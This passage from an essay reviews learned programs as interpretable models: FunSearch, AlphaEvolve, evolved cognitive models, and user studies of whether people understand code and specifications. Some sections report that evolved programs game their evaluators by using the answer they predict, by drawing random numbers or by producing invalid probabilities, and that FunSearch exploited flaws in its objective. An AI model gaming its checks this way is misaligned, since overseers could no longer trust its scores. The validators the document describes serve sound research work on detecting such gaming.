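After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8. The string is two levels deep, and another bracket is allowed. At the same depth in a string of 50 symbols including the marker, the two sides are 0.04 and 0.08. Both have shrunk by the same factor, so the comparison still gives the right answer. This transformer had to learn only brackets, while the coding model had to learn Python, so the better algorithm can't be credited to decompilation. But the program lets a reader see from one line why longer strings cause no trouble, whereas with the circuit someone had to notice that the head was taking an average and then work out what that would do to a long list.

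## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, use a neural network to write programs, whereas decompilation looks for a program inside a trained network. A language model proposes code, an evaluator program runs and scores it, and the best programs go back to the language model as examples for the next round. The language model remains opaque, but anyone can print and run the programs it writes. Some of these programs have broken mathematical records. Others predict the choices of people and animals, which is a harder test of readability because researchers also want those programs to explain the behaviour.

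### One cycle on the cap set problem

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tried FunSearch on the cap set problem. In this problem, a vector is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to collect as many vectors as possible without including three that add up to zero in every position, where a total of 3 or 6 counts as zero. With two digits, there are nine vectors and the largest collection has four, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding 02 would break the rule, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 03. Mathematicians know the maximum only for up to six digits. With eight digits, there are 6,561 vectors, far too many to try every combination.

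The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. In words, it does this:

```
start with an empty set
repeat until nothing more can be added:
    add the allowed vector with the highest priority
score = number of vectors in the set
```

The language model writes only `priority`, a function that gives each vector a number. The first version gives every vector the same number. If the program then takes vectors in numerical order, it ends up with the 256 that contain only 0s and 1s.

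In each cycle, FunSearch picks two earlier versions of `priority` from a database, favouring high scores and short code. It pastes them into a prompt as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the better one second, and adds the first line of an empty function called `priority_v2`. The language model fills in the rest. FunSearch runs the new function and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set. Otherwise, it counts the vectors in the set and stores the function with its score. The database is divided into separate groups, called islands, to keep one idea from dominating. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

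FunSearch found a set of 512 vectors with eight digits each, larger than any previously found for that length. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

### What reading the code added

The function used to build the set of 512 vectors checks whether the same digit appears at matching distances from the two ends of a vector. From this, the researchers worked out by hand a description of the set in terms of reflections. Their description resembles a known construction for six-digit vectors.

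They learned more from the related problem of how fast the largest cap sets grow as vectors get longer. The usual measure is the nth root of the set's size, where n is the number of digits in each vector. For 512 vectors of eight digits, it is about 2.18. Mathematicians want to know how high this number can get. The best lower limits come from "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch wrote a program that builds an admissible set of 12-digit vectors, which raised the lower limit from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

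When the researchers read this program, they noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the digits within any group left it unchanged. They then had FunSearch search only for sets with this kind of symmetry. Because there are far fewer of these, FunSearch could handle longer vectors, and it raised the lower limit to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total improvement came after the researchers had read the code. The best upper limit is 2.756, so the problem is still far from solved. The symmetry is also a property of the set, so a mathematician might have found it by studying the vectors, but the code made it much easier to notice.

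Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch's programs are easier to read than a list of numbers. This is a weak claim, since their largest admissible set has 237,984 vectors and the program for it is a few lines long. They also evolved an easily described rule for packing items into bins as the items arrive. The rule puts an item in the fullest bin that has room only if the item nearly fills the gap, and otherwise usually chooses a bin with more space. This avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fit. With 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the standard method of always choosing the fullest bin that has room. The researchers added the comments in the published code themselves.

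### Longer programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, kept the cycle but removed most of FunSearch's restrictions.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | one Python function | a whole file, in any language |
| Length of that code | up to 10 to 20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Programs sampled | millions | thousands |
| Benefit from larger language models | none | better results |
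| Scores it can optimise | one | several at once |

The language model no longer has to rewrite the whole program; it can name a passage and supply a replacement. Users can also have another language model grade each program for qualities such as simplicity.

AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. The program it evolved in this case searches for multiplication methods rather than being one itself, and it contains random noise, limits that rise and fall, and a function called `hallucinate` that replaces some values at random. Someone who understood every line would know how the search works but not why 48 multiplications are enough. FunSearch's programs build their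 sets directly, so a pattern in the set tends to show up in the code. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct programs like these suit problems with very symmetric solutions, and that search programs work better on other problems.

Their most readable example assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. With shorter names, it comes down to this:

```
cpu = processor power the job needs / power free on the machine
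mem = memory the job needs / memory free on the machine
score = -(cpu + mem + mem/cpu + cpu/mem)
```

If a job would take half of a machine's free processor power and half of its free memory, the score is -3. If it would take half of the power and 80% of the memory on another machine, the score is about -3.5, so the first machine is the better choice. The last two terms penalise imbalance, which could leave a machine with processor power it can't use because its memory is full. Here `cpu` is the share of free processor power that the job would take, though the original code calls it `cpu_residual`, which sounds like the power left over.

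Google uses this rule across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of computing resources. Novikov and colleagues preferred it to a neural policy because it performed better and was easier to interpret and debug, though they don't give figures for the comparison. This is a rare case in which readability influenced what a company deployed.

Other groups soon built similar open-source systems, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several. One weakness of the approach is that language models are poor at choosing exact numbers. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025), Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues let the language model decide the structure of a robot controller and used separate software to tune its numbers, of which there were usually fewer than 20. The reward for a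 simulated four-legged robot rose from 62 to 181. Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues describe the controllers as interpretable but did not test whether people understand them.

### Programs that predict choices

In a common experiment, a person or animal chooses repeatedly between options that pay different rewards. Psychologists write models that predict each choice from the earlier ones. Many of these keep a value for each option and update it after every reward:

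`new value = old value + rate * (reward - old value)`

If an option has a value of 40 and yields a reward of 60, a learning rate of 0.3 raises its value to 46. The model is then more likely to choose options with higher values.

In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used FunSearch to evolve programs that model how three species make choices. For each species, the programs predicted choices better than the best handmade model. A later study by some of the same researchers, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), reported that the programs did not predict as well as neural networks.

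*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) found that recurrent networks with only one to four units often beat classical cognitive models. A patient reader might be able to work through a network that small, so choosing a network over a program doesn't always mean accepting a black box.

### Rock, paper, scissors

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, February 2026) used AlphaEvolve to compare people with language models. The data covered 411 people playing rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple computer opponents, in games of 300 rounds. Four language models played the same opponents under similar instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they detected their opponents' patterns sooner. The fourth model,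 GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the games went on.

For each kind of player, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that predict the next move. A program's score is roughly the average probability it gives to the move actually played, so random guessing scores one third. The best programs predicted all five kinds of player clearly better than a handmade model from behavioural game theory. They did about as well as a recurrent network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and better for the other three.

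Wang and colleagues also wanted simple programs. They measured simplicity by Halstead effort, an old formula from software engineering that estimates how much work a program takes to understand. It counts operators, such as `+`, and operands, which are variables and constants:

`volume = (all operators + all operands) * log2(different operators + different operands)`

`difficulty = (different operators / 2) * (all operands / different operands)`

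`effort = volume * difficulty`

The rule `a + b + c >= 2` has three operators, two of them different, and four different operands, so its effort is about 18. Written as `(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)`, its effort is about 51, not counting brackets. The order seems right. But the formula ignores what the names mean, so replacing them with random names would not change the result. It also gives 18 for the incorrect rule `a + b + c == 2`.

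Many of the evolved programs predicted almost equally well but differed greatly in effort. Wang and colleagues therefore studied the simplest program that scored within 0.005 of the best.

The chosen programs have a similar outline. Each learns how well its own moves score and keeps a record of the opponent's moves to predict the next one. They differ mainly in this record. The program for people stores three numbers, for how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The Gemini programs store nine, because they count separately what the opponent does after each of the three moves. The GPT-5.1 program stores 27. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in a repeating cycle. The three numbers in the program for people soon become equal and don't help predict the next move, while a table of nine shows the pattern immediately. The program for people still has some way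 to respond, because it also learns which of its moves score well after each combination of previous moves.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why the stronger language models win more. They call the programs "mechanistic hypotheses" and don't claim that players really decide this way. This caution is justified, because several programs fit almost equally well, and choosing the simplest is a sensible rule but not evidence that the player's own method is simple. In addition, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the programs, and its training text probably included the standard theories, so it is not very surprising that the programs keep track of rewards and opponents. The differences between the programs are more informative, because the same model wrote them all. Wang and colleagues did not look for the tables inside the language models, but they propose this as a next step.

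### The price of a close fit

Kasenberg and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost by keeping programs readable, using five datasets from people, monkeys, flies and two groups of rats. They first had AlphaEvolve search for the most accurate programs, regardless of complexity. The best programs predicted about as well as recurrent networks on average, though slightly worse on the human data. They had good comments and familiar variable names, but the researchers still found them repetitive and far too long. The programs' Halstead effort was almost 13 times that of the handmade models.

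In a second stage, AlphaEvolve simplified the programs while keeping a fixed share of their advantage over the handmade models. Another language model then rewrote the simplified programs to make them easier to read.

| Share of the advantage kept | Halstead effort, compared with the best-fitting programs | The researchers' impression |
|---|---|---|
| at least 90% | 30% | often impossible to understand fully |
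| at least 75% | 14% | understandable with moderate effort |
| at least 50% | 10% | easy to understand |

The simplest programs took less effort than the handmade models by the same measure, and nearly all the simplified programs still predicted better than those models. The impressions come from experts judging their own system's output, so other readers may not share them.

The programs also gave the researchers new ideas. In the human experiment, people chose among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. On first reading, the researchers thought the programs gradually updated the chosen option's value, as in the formula above. Software that removed parts of the code one by one showed that the latest reward could simply replace the old value. The other options' values drifted towards the average of recent rewards.

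Suppose an option pays 90 and then 30. Its value is now 30, while the 90 has raised the values of the other options. The program therefore predicts, oddly, that a high reward encourages people to repeat a choice immediately afterwards but to switch later. The researchers had not been looking for this pattern, but they found it when they checked the data. The program could still be wrong about how people remember rewards.

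### Programs that break the rules

A program can also predict well by invalid means. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for a task in which people make two choices in a row. Some programs used the choice they were supposed to predict. Others drew random numbers, so they could give different outputs for the same input.

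The researchers' system, DisCo, includes a validator that catches such programs before scoring. For example, it runs each program twice to check that the answers agree, and scrambles later data to check that earlier predictions don't change. In one comparison without the validator, 17.8% of the accepted programs gave inconsistent answers and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. The average score still improved from 218 to 158 (lower is better), so anyone who looked only at the score would have thought the search had gone better without the validator. In another comparison that started from a different program, removing the validator made little difference to the score.

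They also tested GeCCo, an earlier system that lets the language model change the code that calculates the score. On each of three tasks, two of its five final programs were invalid. Some had probabilities that didn't add up to 1, the same trick that Karwowski and colleagues found in probabilistic programs written by language models. Software found these errors, though a careful reader could also find them in the code.

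### An opaque author and unread proofs

A reader can work out what an evolved program does, but not why the language model wrote it. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that FunSearch's main loop had to run millions of times, and nobody could read that many attempts. Alexander Novikov, who worked on both systems, said in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that FunSearch's language models were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the cap set problem. Novikov credited the discoveries to many small improvements to the code. If so, selecting programs by their scores explains much of FunSearch's success. It probably explains less of AlphaEvolve's success, since AlphaEvolve does better with stronger language models.

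It hardly matters where a program came from if it produces a cap set, because a computer can check the result. Any two vectors have exactly one third vector that would bring their sum to zero, so checking all 512 vectors takes 130,816 pairs. The source matters more for a model of human behaviour, because the tendencies of whatever wrote the program affect which explanations people get to consider.

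Checking a mathematical proof doesn't require understanding it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, or 340,000 pages at 50 lines to a page, and was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version with 76,000 lines, or about 1,500 pages, followed within a week. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one too, with the computer checks reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody has to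 read those pages to know that the hypothesis is true, but understanding why it is true requires an explanation that a person can follow.

People still have to understand what the computer is checking. In Lean, this is the statement of the theorem, which is much shorter than the proof. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, it is the evaluator, and a mistake there can be hard to spot. Novikov recalled that FunSearch sometimes tried to exploit flaws in its objective. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months refining their goals because they discovered some necessary constraints only after the experiments had begun.

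## Tests of whether readers understand programs

Researchers who call a learned program interpretable usually print an example and leave readers to judge. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, wrote that nobody had systematically tested the claim for policies written as code. They suspected the reason was cost, since such a study needs people who can program and who also know the game or machine the policy controls. The gap remains, and two papers from May 2026, on DiPRL and on factory schedules, leave studies with people to future work. Hu and colleagues do warn in the DiPRL paper that users may trust a policy too much because its syntax is readable.

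In the scheduling paper, Hu and colleagues suggest automatically checking that a language model's explanation mentions only quantities that appear in the program and gets the sign of each weight right. ChatGPT's mistaken remark about balanced resources might well have passed this check, because it matches the sign of the weight on the misleadingly named "machine load balance".

### People reading formal rules

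The most direct evidence about human readers comes from formal specifications, which are close relatives of programs. A program tells a robot what to do next, while a specification lists conditions that the robot's path must meet and leaves the rest open. Some systems learn specifications from data, and their designers often describe the results as interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, quote one in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. With words in place of the symbols, it looks like this:

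```
if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491:
    v_y must stay at or above 3.31 from time 473 to 490
else:
    y must be below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491
```

They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this kind of interpretability. None had tested it on anyone except the authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the field that such specifications come from. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. In each case, participants saw a map and a specification and decided whether every path that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no path could meet it, or that it allowed blue to lose.

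On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have been right about half the time.

Participants leaned towards "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. For example, a specification might require the blue player to be at the flag at some time in the first 20 steps and at home at some time in the same 20 steps. Readers can easily picture a winning path that meets both conditions, but a player who waits at home for one step, walks to the flag and stays there also meets them, without ever bringing the flag back. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it.

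Participants read some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees, and the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main difficulty, although participants preferred the English. Longer specifications were not significantly harder either, though none was very long (17 to 49 symbols).

People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher. They were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. The finding is tentative, since there were only 13 experts, and experts in formal methods don't necessarily spend their time checking specifications by hand.

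People may still be able to read programs. A policy such as the one-line program for balancing a pole gives one action for each situation, so a reader can try it on one situation at a time, whereas a specification allows many paths and the reader has to think about all of them. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers trained in a similar logic judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those readers did better, although they also had only two answers to choose from. The capture-the-flag result is more relevant to whether someone can approve a program by reading it, because approval means ruling out bad behaviour in every situation.

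In a follow-up with the same short title, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by making them work through examples. They gave 55 people ten specifications each for a similar game. One group simply judged whether each specification was valid. The other two groups first had to draw paths on the map that met the specification, either three winning paths to call it valid or one losing path to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, software also checked whether each path met the specification.

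Average accuracy was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because participants now had two possible answers instead of three. The experiment could also have missed a useful effect. The standard deviation of participants' scores was about 15 percentage points, so with 18 people in each group, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. The scoring also disadvantaged the group that got feedback. Its members could give up after three failed attempts at drawing a path, but they then had to guess, and Hurley and colleagues counted every such guess as wrong.

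### Seeing how a model works

Being able to see inside a model can make its mistakes harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed people models that estimated apartment prices in New York. All participants saw the same estimates, but only some saw the formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment. People who saw the two-fact formula were better at predicting the model's estimates. But people who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. If the experiment had measured only simulatability, meaning how well people can predict a model's output, the two-fact formula would have looked like a success.

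Looking at code helped in a smaller study of program synthesis. In *Interpretable Program Synthesis*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) worked with a system that writes regular expressions from examples of text that should and shouldn't match. For example, they describe a user who wants to find numbers separated by commas. All her positive examples happen to contain an 8 and a 9, so the system proposes patterns such as "ends with 8 or 9", and anyone who can read the pattern can see what went wrong.

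Their version of the system also shows the patterns it has tried and lets users tell it which kinds to avoid or try first. Eighteen students worked on three difficult tasks, and they succeeded significantly more often with this version than with one that hid the search. The students could both see and steer the search, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from reading. The same paper describes an older system, Peridot, which asked users to confirm its guesses. This worked badly because people tended to say yes to everything, much like the participants who kept answering "valid".

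### Running time and length as substitutes

Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers measure the program instead. Wang and colleagues, for example, used Halstead effort to choose among programs evolved by AlphaEvolve. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) based two measures on Lipton's idea of simulatability. They used the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

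They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The policies were linear rules, small networks, decision trees, and trees that test weighted sums.

Kohler and colleagues had to rewrite every policy in plain Python before measuring it, a step they call unfolding. Software normally loads a policy from a file and runs it with a line such as `action = policy.predict(s)`, which looks the same for a linear rule and a network. The library behind that line may also carry out many operations at once, so a large policy can run almost as fast as a small one. Without unfolding, policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores whatever their size, although an earlier user study had found that a tree's size affects how interpretable people consider it.

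Unfolding writes every operation out in order. This is their linear rule for driving a weak car up a hill, with names in place of the original symbols:

```
left  =  0.969*position - 30.830*speed + 0.575
coast = -0.205*position + 22.592*speed - 0.63
right = -0.763*position +  8.237*speed + 0.054
take the action with the highest score
```

At the bottom of the valley, the position is about -0.5. If the car is rolling right at a speed of 0.02, the scores are -0.53, -0.08 and 0.60, so the engine pushes right. If it is rolling left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, -0.98 and 0.27, so the engine pushes left. The car gains momentum because the engine always pushes in the direction it is already moving.

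Tree policies were more interpretable than network policies when measured by running time, but when measured by size, a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. This fits Lipton's point that a very large tree can still have short paths. A small network can be written in a few lines of arithmetic, but every decision uses all of them.

No kind of policy was best on every task. A network balanced reward and readability best for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did so for Pong, whichever measure was used. None of the small policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game in which the policy receives 180 numbers at every step.

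Kohler and colleagues did not test their measures on people. They point out that their running-time results agree with older user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. They also found that networks with better scores took less time to verify. But running time is a poor guide to how hard a program is for a person to understand. A processor multiplies 0.969 by -0.5 about as quickly as it compares two numbers, while most people find the multiplication much harder. Counting bytes also penalises good names, since `position` takes up twice as much space as the original `s[0]`.

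Loops are also a problem for unfolding. It writes out every repetition, so if the number of repetitions depends on the situation, the size of the unfolded program changes from one step to the next. Kohler and colleagues think they could adapt the method, but it is currently hard to apply to code that is short because it contains a loop, and this brevity is one of the main advantages programs have over trees.

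### A language model as the reader

Bashir and colleagues replaced the human reader with GPT-4. One copy of the model receives a program and explains it in ordinary English. Another copy receives only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and tries to write the program again. If the new program behaves like the original, the explanation must have contained what mattered. They call the result the LINT score:

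`LINT = (1/n) * sum over all n programs p of B(p, rebuild(explain(p)))`

B measures how similarly two programs behave, from 0 to 1. If three programs get B scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, their LINT score is 0.8. The system makes five attempts to rebuild each program from its explanation and counts only the best.

The explanation must not dictate the code. Otherwise, a model could explain a neural network by listing its weights, and the second copy could rebuild the network perfectly without either of them understanding it. The instructions therefore require a general explanation without programming jargon. A third copy of GPT-4 checks for jargon and requests a new explanation if it finds any.

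To test whether the score measures anything useful, Bashir and colleagues compared ordinary programs with obfuscated ones. They chose ten simple tasks in the programming language C, such as calculating factorials, sorting and playing tic-tac-toe. For each task, they paired an ordinary program with a winning entry from the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entrants try to make working code as hard to understand as possible. GPT-4 rebuilt all the ordinary programs and none of the obfuscated ones. Its explanation of one obfuscated program was unhelpful, describing items that switched from "normal" to "greater than normal".

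This is a very easy test because the two groups differ so much. The ordinary programs also solve textbook problems, so once an explanation makes clear that a program calculates factorials, for example, a language model can write one from memory.

The second test used policies for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players collect resources, build bases and train units to fight each other. Twenty policies came from a program synthesiser and ten from human programmers. The researchers made them harder to read by adding lines that had no effect, 10 or 23 for the learned policies and 38 or 71 for the handwritten ones. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original, and how often it got the same result (a win, draw or loss) against ten opponents. The last column is a comparison in which another learned policy, picked at random from the same set, takes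 the place of the rebuilt one.

| | No useless lines | Some useless lines | More useless lines | Random other policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, same action | 94% | 87% | 73% | 73% |
| Learned, same result | 84% | 71% | 49% | 62% |
| Handwritten, same action | 98% | 92% | 85% | – |
| Handwritten, same result | 95% | 84% | 80% | – |

The scores fall as the number of useless lines increases, which Bashir and colleagues had predicted. For the learned policies, 23 useless lines were enough to make the rebuilt policy no more like the original than another policy from the set. The result depends on GPT-4 as well as on the code. Software can often find and delete lines that do nothing, as it did with the programs learned through TerpreT, so a person who knew this could start with a much cleaner program.

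A rebuilt policy can also match the original's behavior by luck. One original policy put training workers first because of where that instruction appeared in the code. The rebuilt version lost that order but behaved the same way, because at the start of a match the player doesn't yet have the resources or the ability to build anything else. With different starting resources, the two might have behaved differently.

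Bashir and colleagues describe the score as an inexpensive aid and still regard user studies as the gold standard. They note that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a beginner who hopes to learn from the policies, so a high score doesn't mean the beginner would understand them. A program in a language unfamiliar to GPT-4 may also get a low score even if its intended readers would find it clear. They advise against training a system to maximise the score, because the system could learn to pass along code disguised as English.

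Networks that a language model wrote by hand for Mehta and colleagues also passed almost the same test. Nobody has yet used such a test to compare learned programs with networks trained for the same tasks.

### Whether models and people find the same code hard

A language model can stand in for human readers only if it has trouble with the same code. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) examines this using data from an earlier study. In that study, 63 students and professional developers read short pieces of Java code, said whether they understood them and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. They said they understood the code in 69.5% of cases but got at least half of the questions right in only 50.2%, which suggests that people overestimate their understanding of code as well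 as of formal logic.

Rong and colleagues tested nine language models, of which GPT-4o was among the strongest. In one test, the models answered the same questions as the people. In another, each model summarised a piece of code 50 times, assuming that a model that understands the code will summarise it similarly each time. Two further tests used stronger models, such as GPT-5, to write a reference summary or to judge whether the summaries were correct.

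The better models reached F1 scores of about 72% when the researchers compared their results with those of the human readers, which the researchers call partial or moderate alignment. But people had understood the code in about 57% of the cases, so a model that labelled everything as understandable would have a precision of 57%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 72.6%. Several models got exactly these figures. AUC is the chance that code people understood gets a higher score than code they didn't. It was close to 0.5 for most of the models, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

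The paper's main conclusion is that models agree most closely with professional developers. In the test with reference summaries, most models had an F1 score of 86.4% for professionals and 59.2% for undergraduates. But labelling everything as understandable would produce the same pattern, because professionals understood more of the code. The AUC results are better evidence. With the most favourable cut-off for each model, AUC rose to between 0.59 and 0.71 for professionals but stayed near 0.5 for undergraduates and master's students. Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results somewhat inflates even these figures.

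Rong and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a bachelor's student or a senior engineer did not reliably bring it closer to that group, and they conclude that such instructions are not enough to imitate readers with different levels of expertise. The models they tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones surely understand more code. That may make newer models worse substitutes for beginners, because a reader who finds everything easy can't tell which parts other people will find hard.

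### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments gave one group of people a learned program and another group a neural network that does the same job. The apartment study comes closest, because its visible and hidden models made identical estimates. Transformer Programs would allow a similar comparison, since the trained network and the Python code give the same answers. If readers of the code did better, the difference would have to come from the form of the model. A separate experiment could compare the best available program with the best available network, which may be more accurate, to see how much accuracy, if any, is lost in practice by choosing the readable model.

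Both groups would need comparable tools. People reading the code can use a debugger, so people studying the network should have the best tools for that, such as circuit diagrams and tested descriptions of neurons. The inputs should have the same names in both versions. Giving some readers a copy of the program with random names would show how much of its advantage comes from the names, which is what Wentworth's relabelling argument is about. Another group should see only examples of inputs and outputs, because people can often learn to predict a model without looking inside it.

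The researchers would also have to choose the programs at random from everything their system produces, because the examples in papers tend to be the clearest ones.

Tests should ask readers to do more than predict outputs, such as find a planted mistake, change the model so that it behaves differently in one situation, or decide whether it can ever take a forbidden action. About half of the models should contain a mistake, and researchers should report results for sound and faulty models separately. Otherwise, readers who approve every model would appear to do reasonably well. The histogram program that could never output 7 would be a good test item, because its counting code is correct and the fault is in a separate file. Asking readers how confident they are would show whether readable code makes them too trusting.

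About 36 people in each group would usually be enough for such an experiment to detect a difference of ten percentage points, if scores vary as much as they did in Hurley and colleagues' study. The experiment would also need separate groups of programmers, subject specialists and beginners, and models of several sizes. Testing only the three-input rule would reveal little, because the single neuron is about as easy to read as the code. Testing a 2,000-line ranking program would also reveal little if neither group could explain it, just as the people who took it apart could not.
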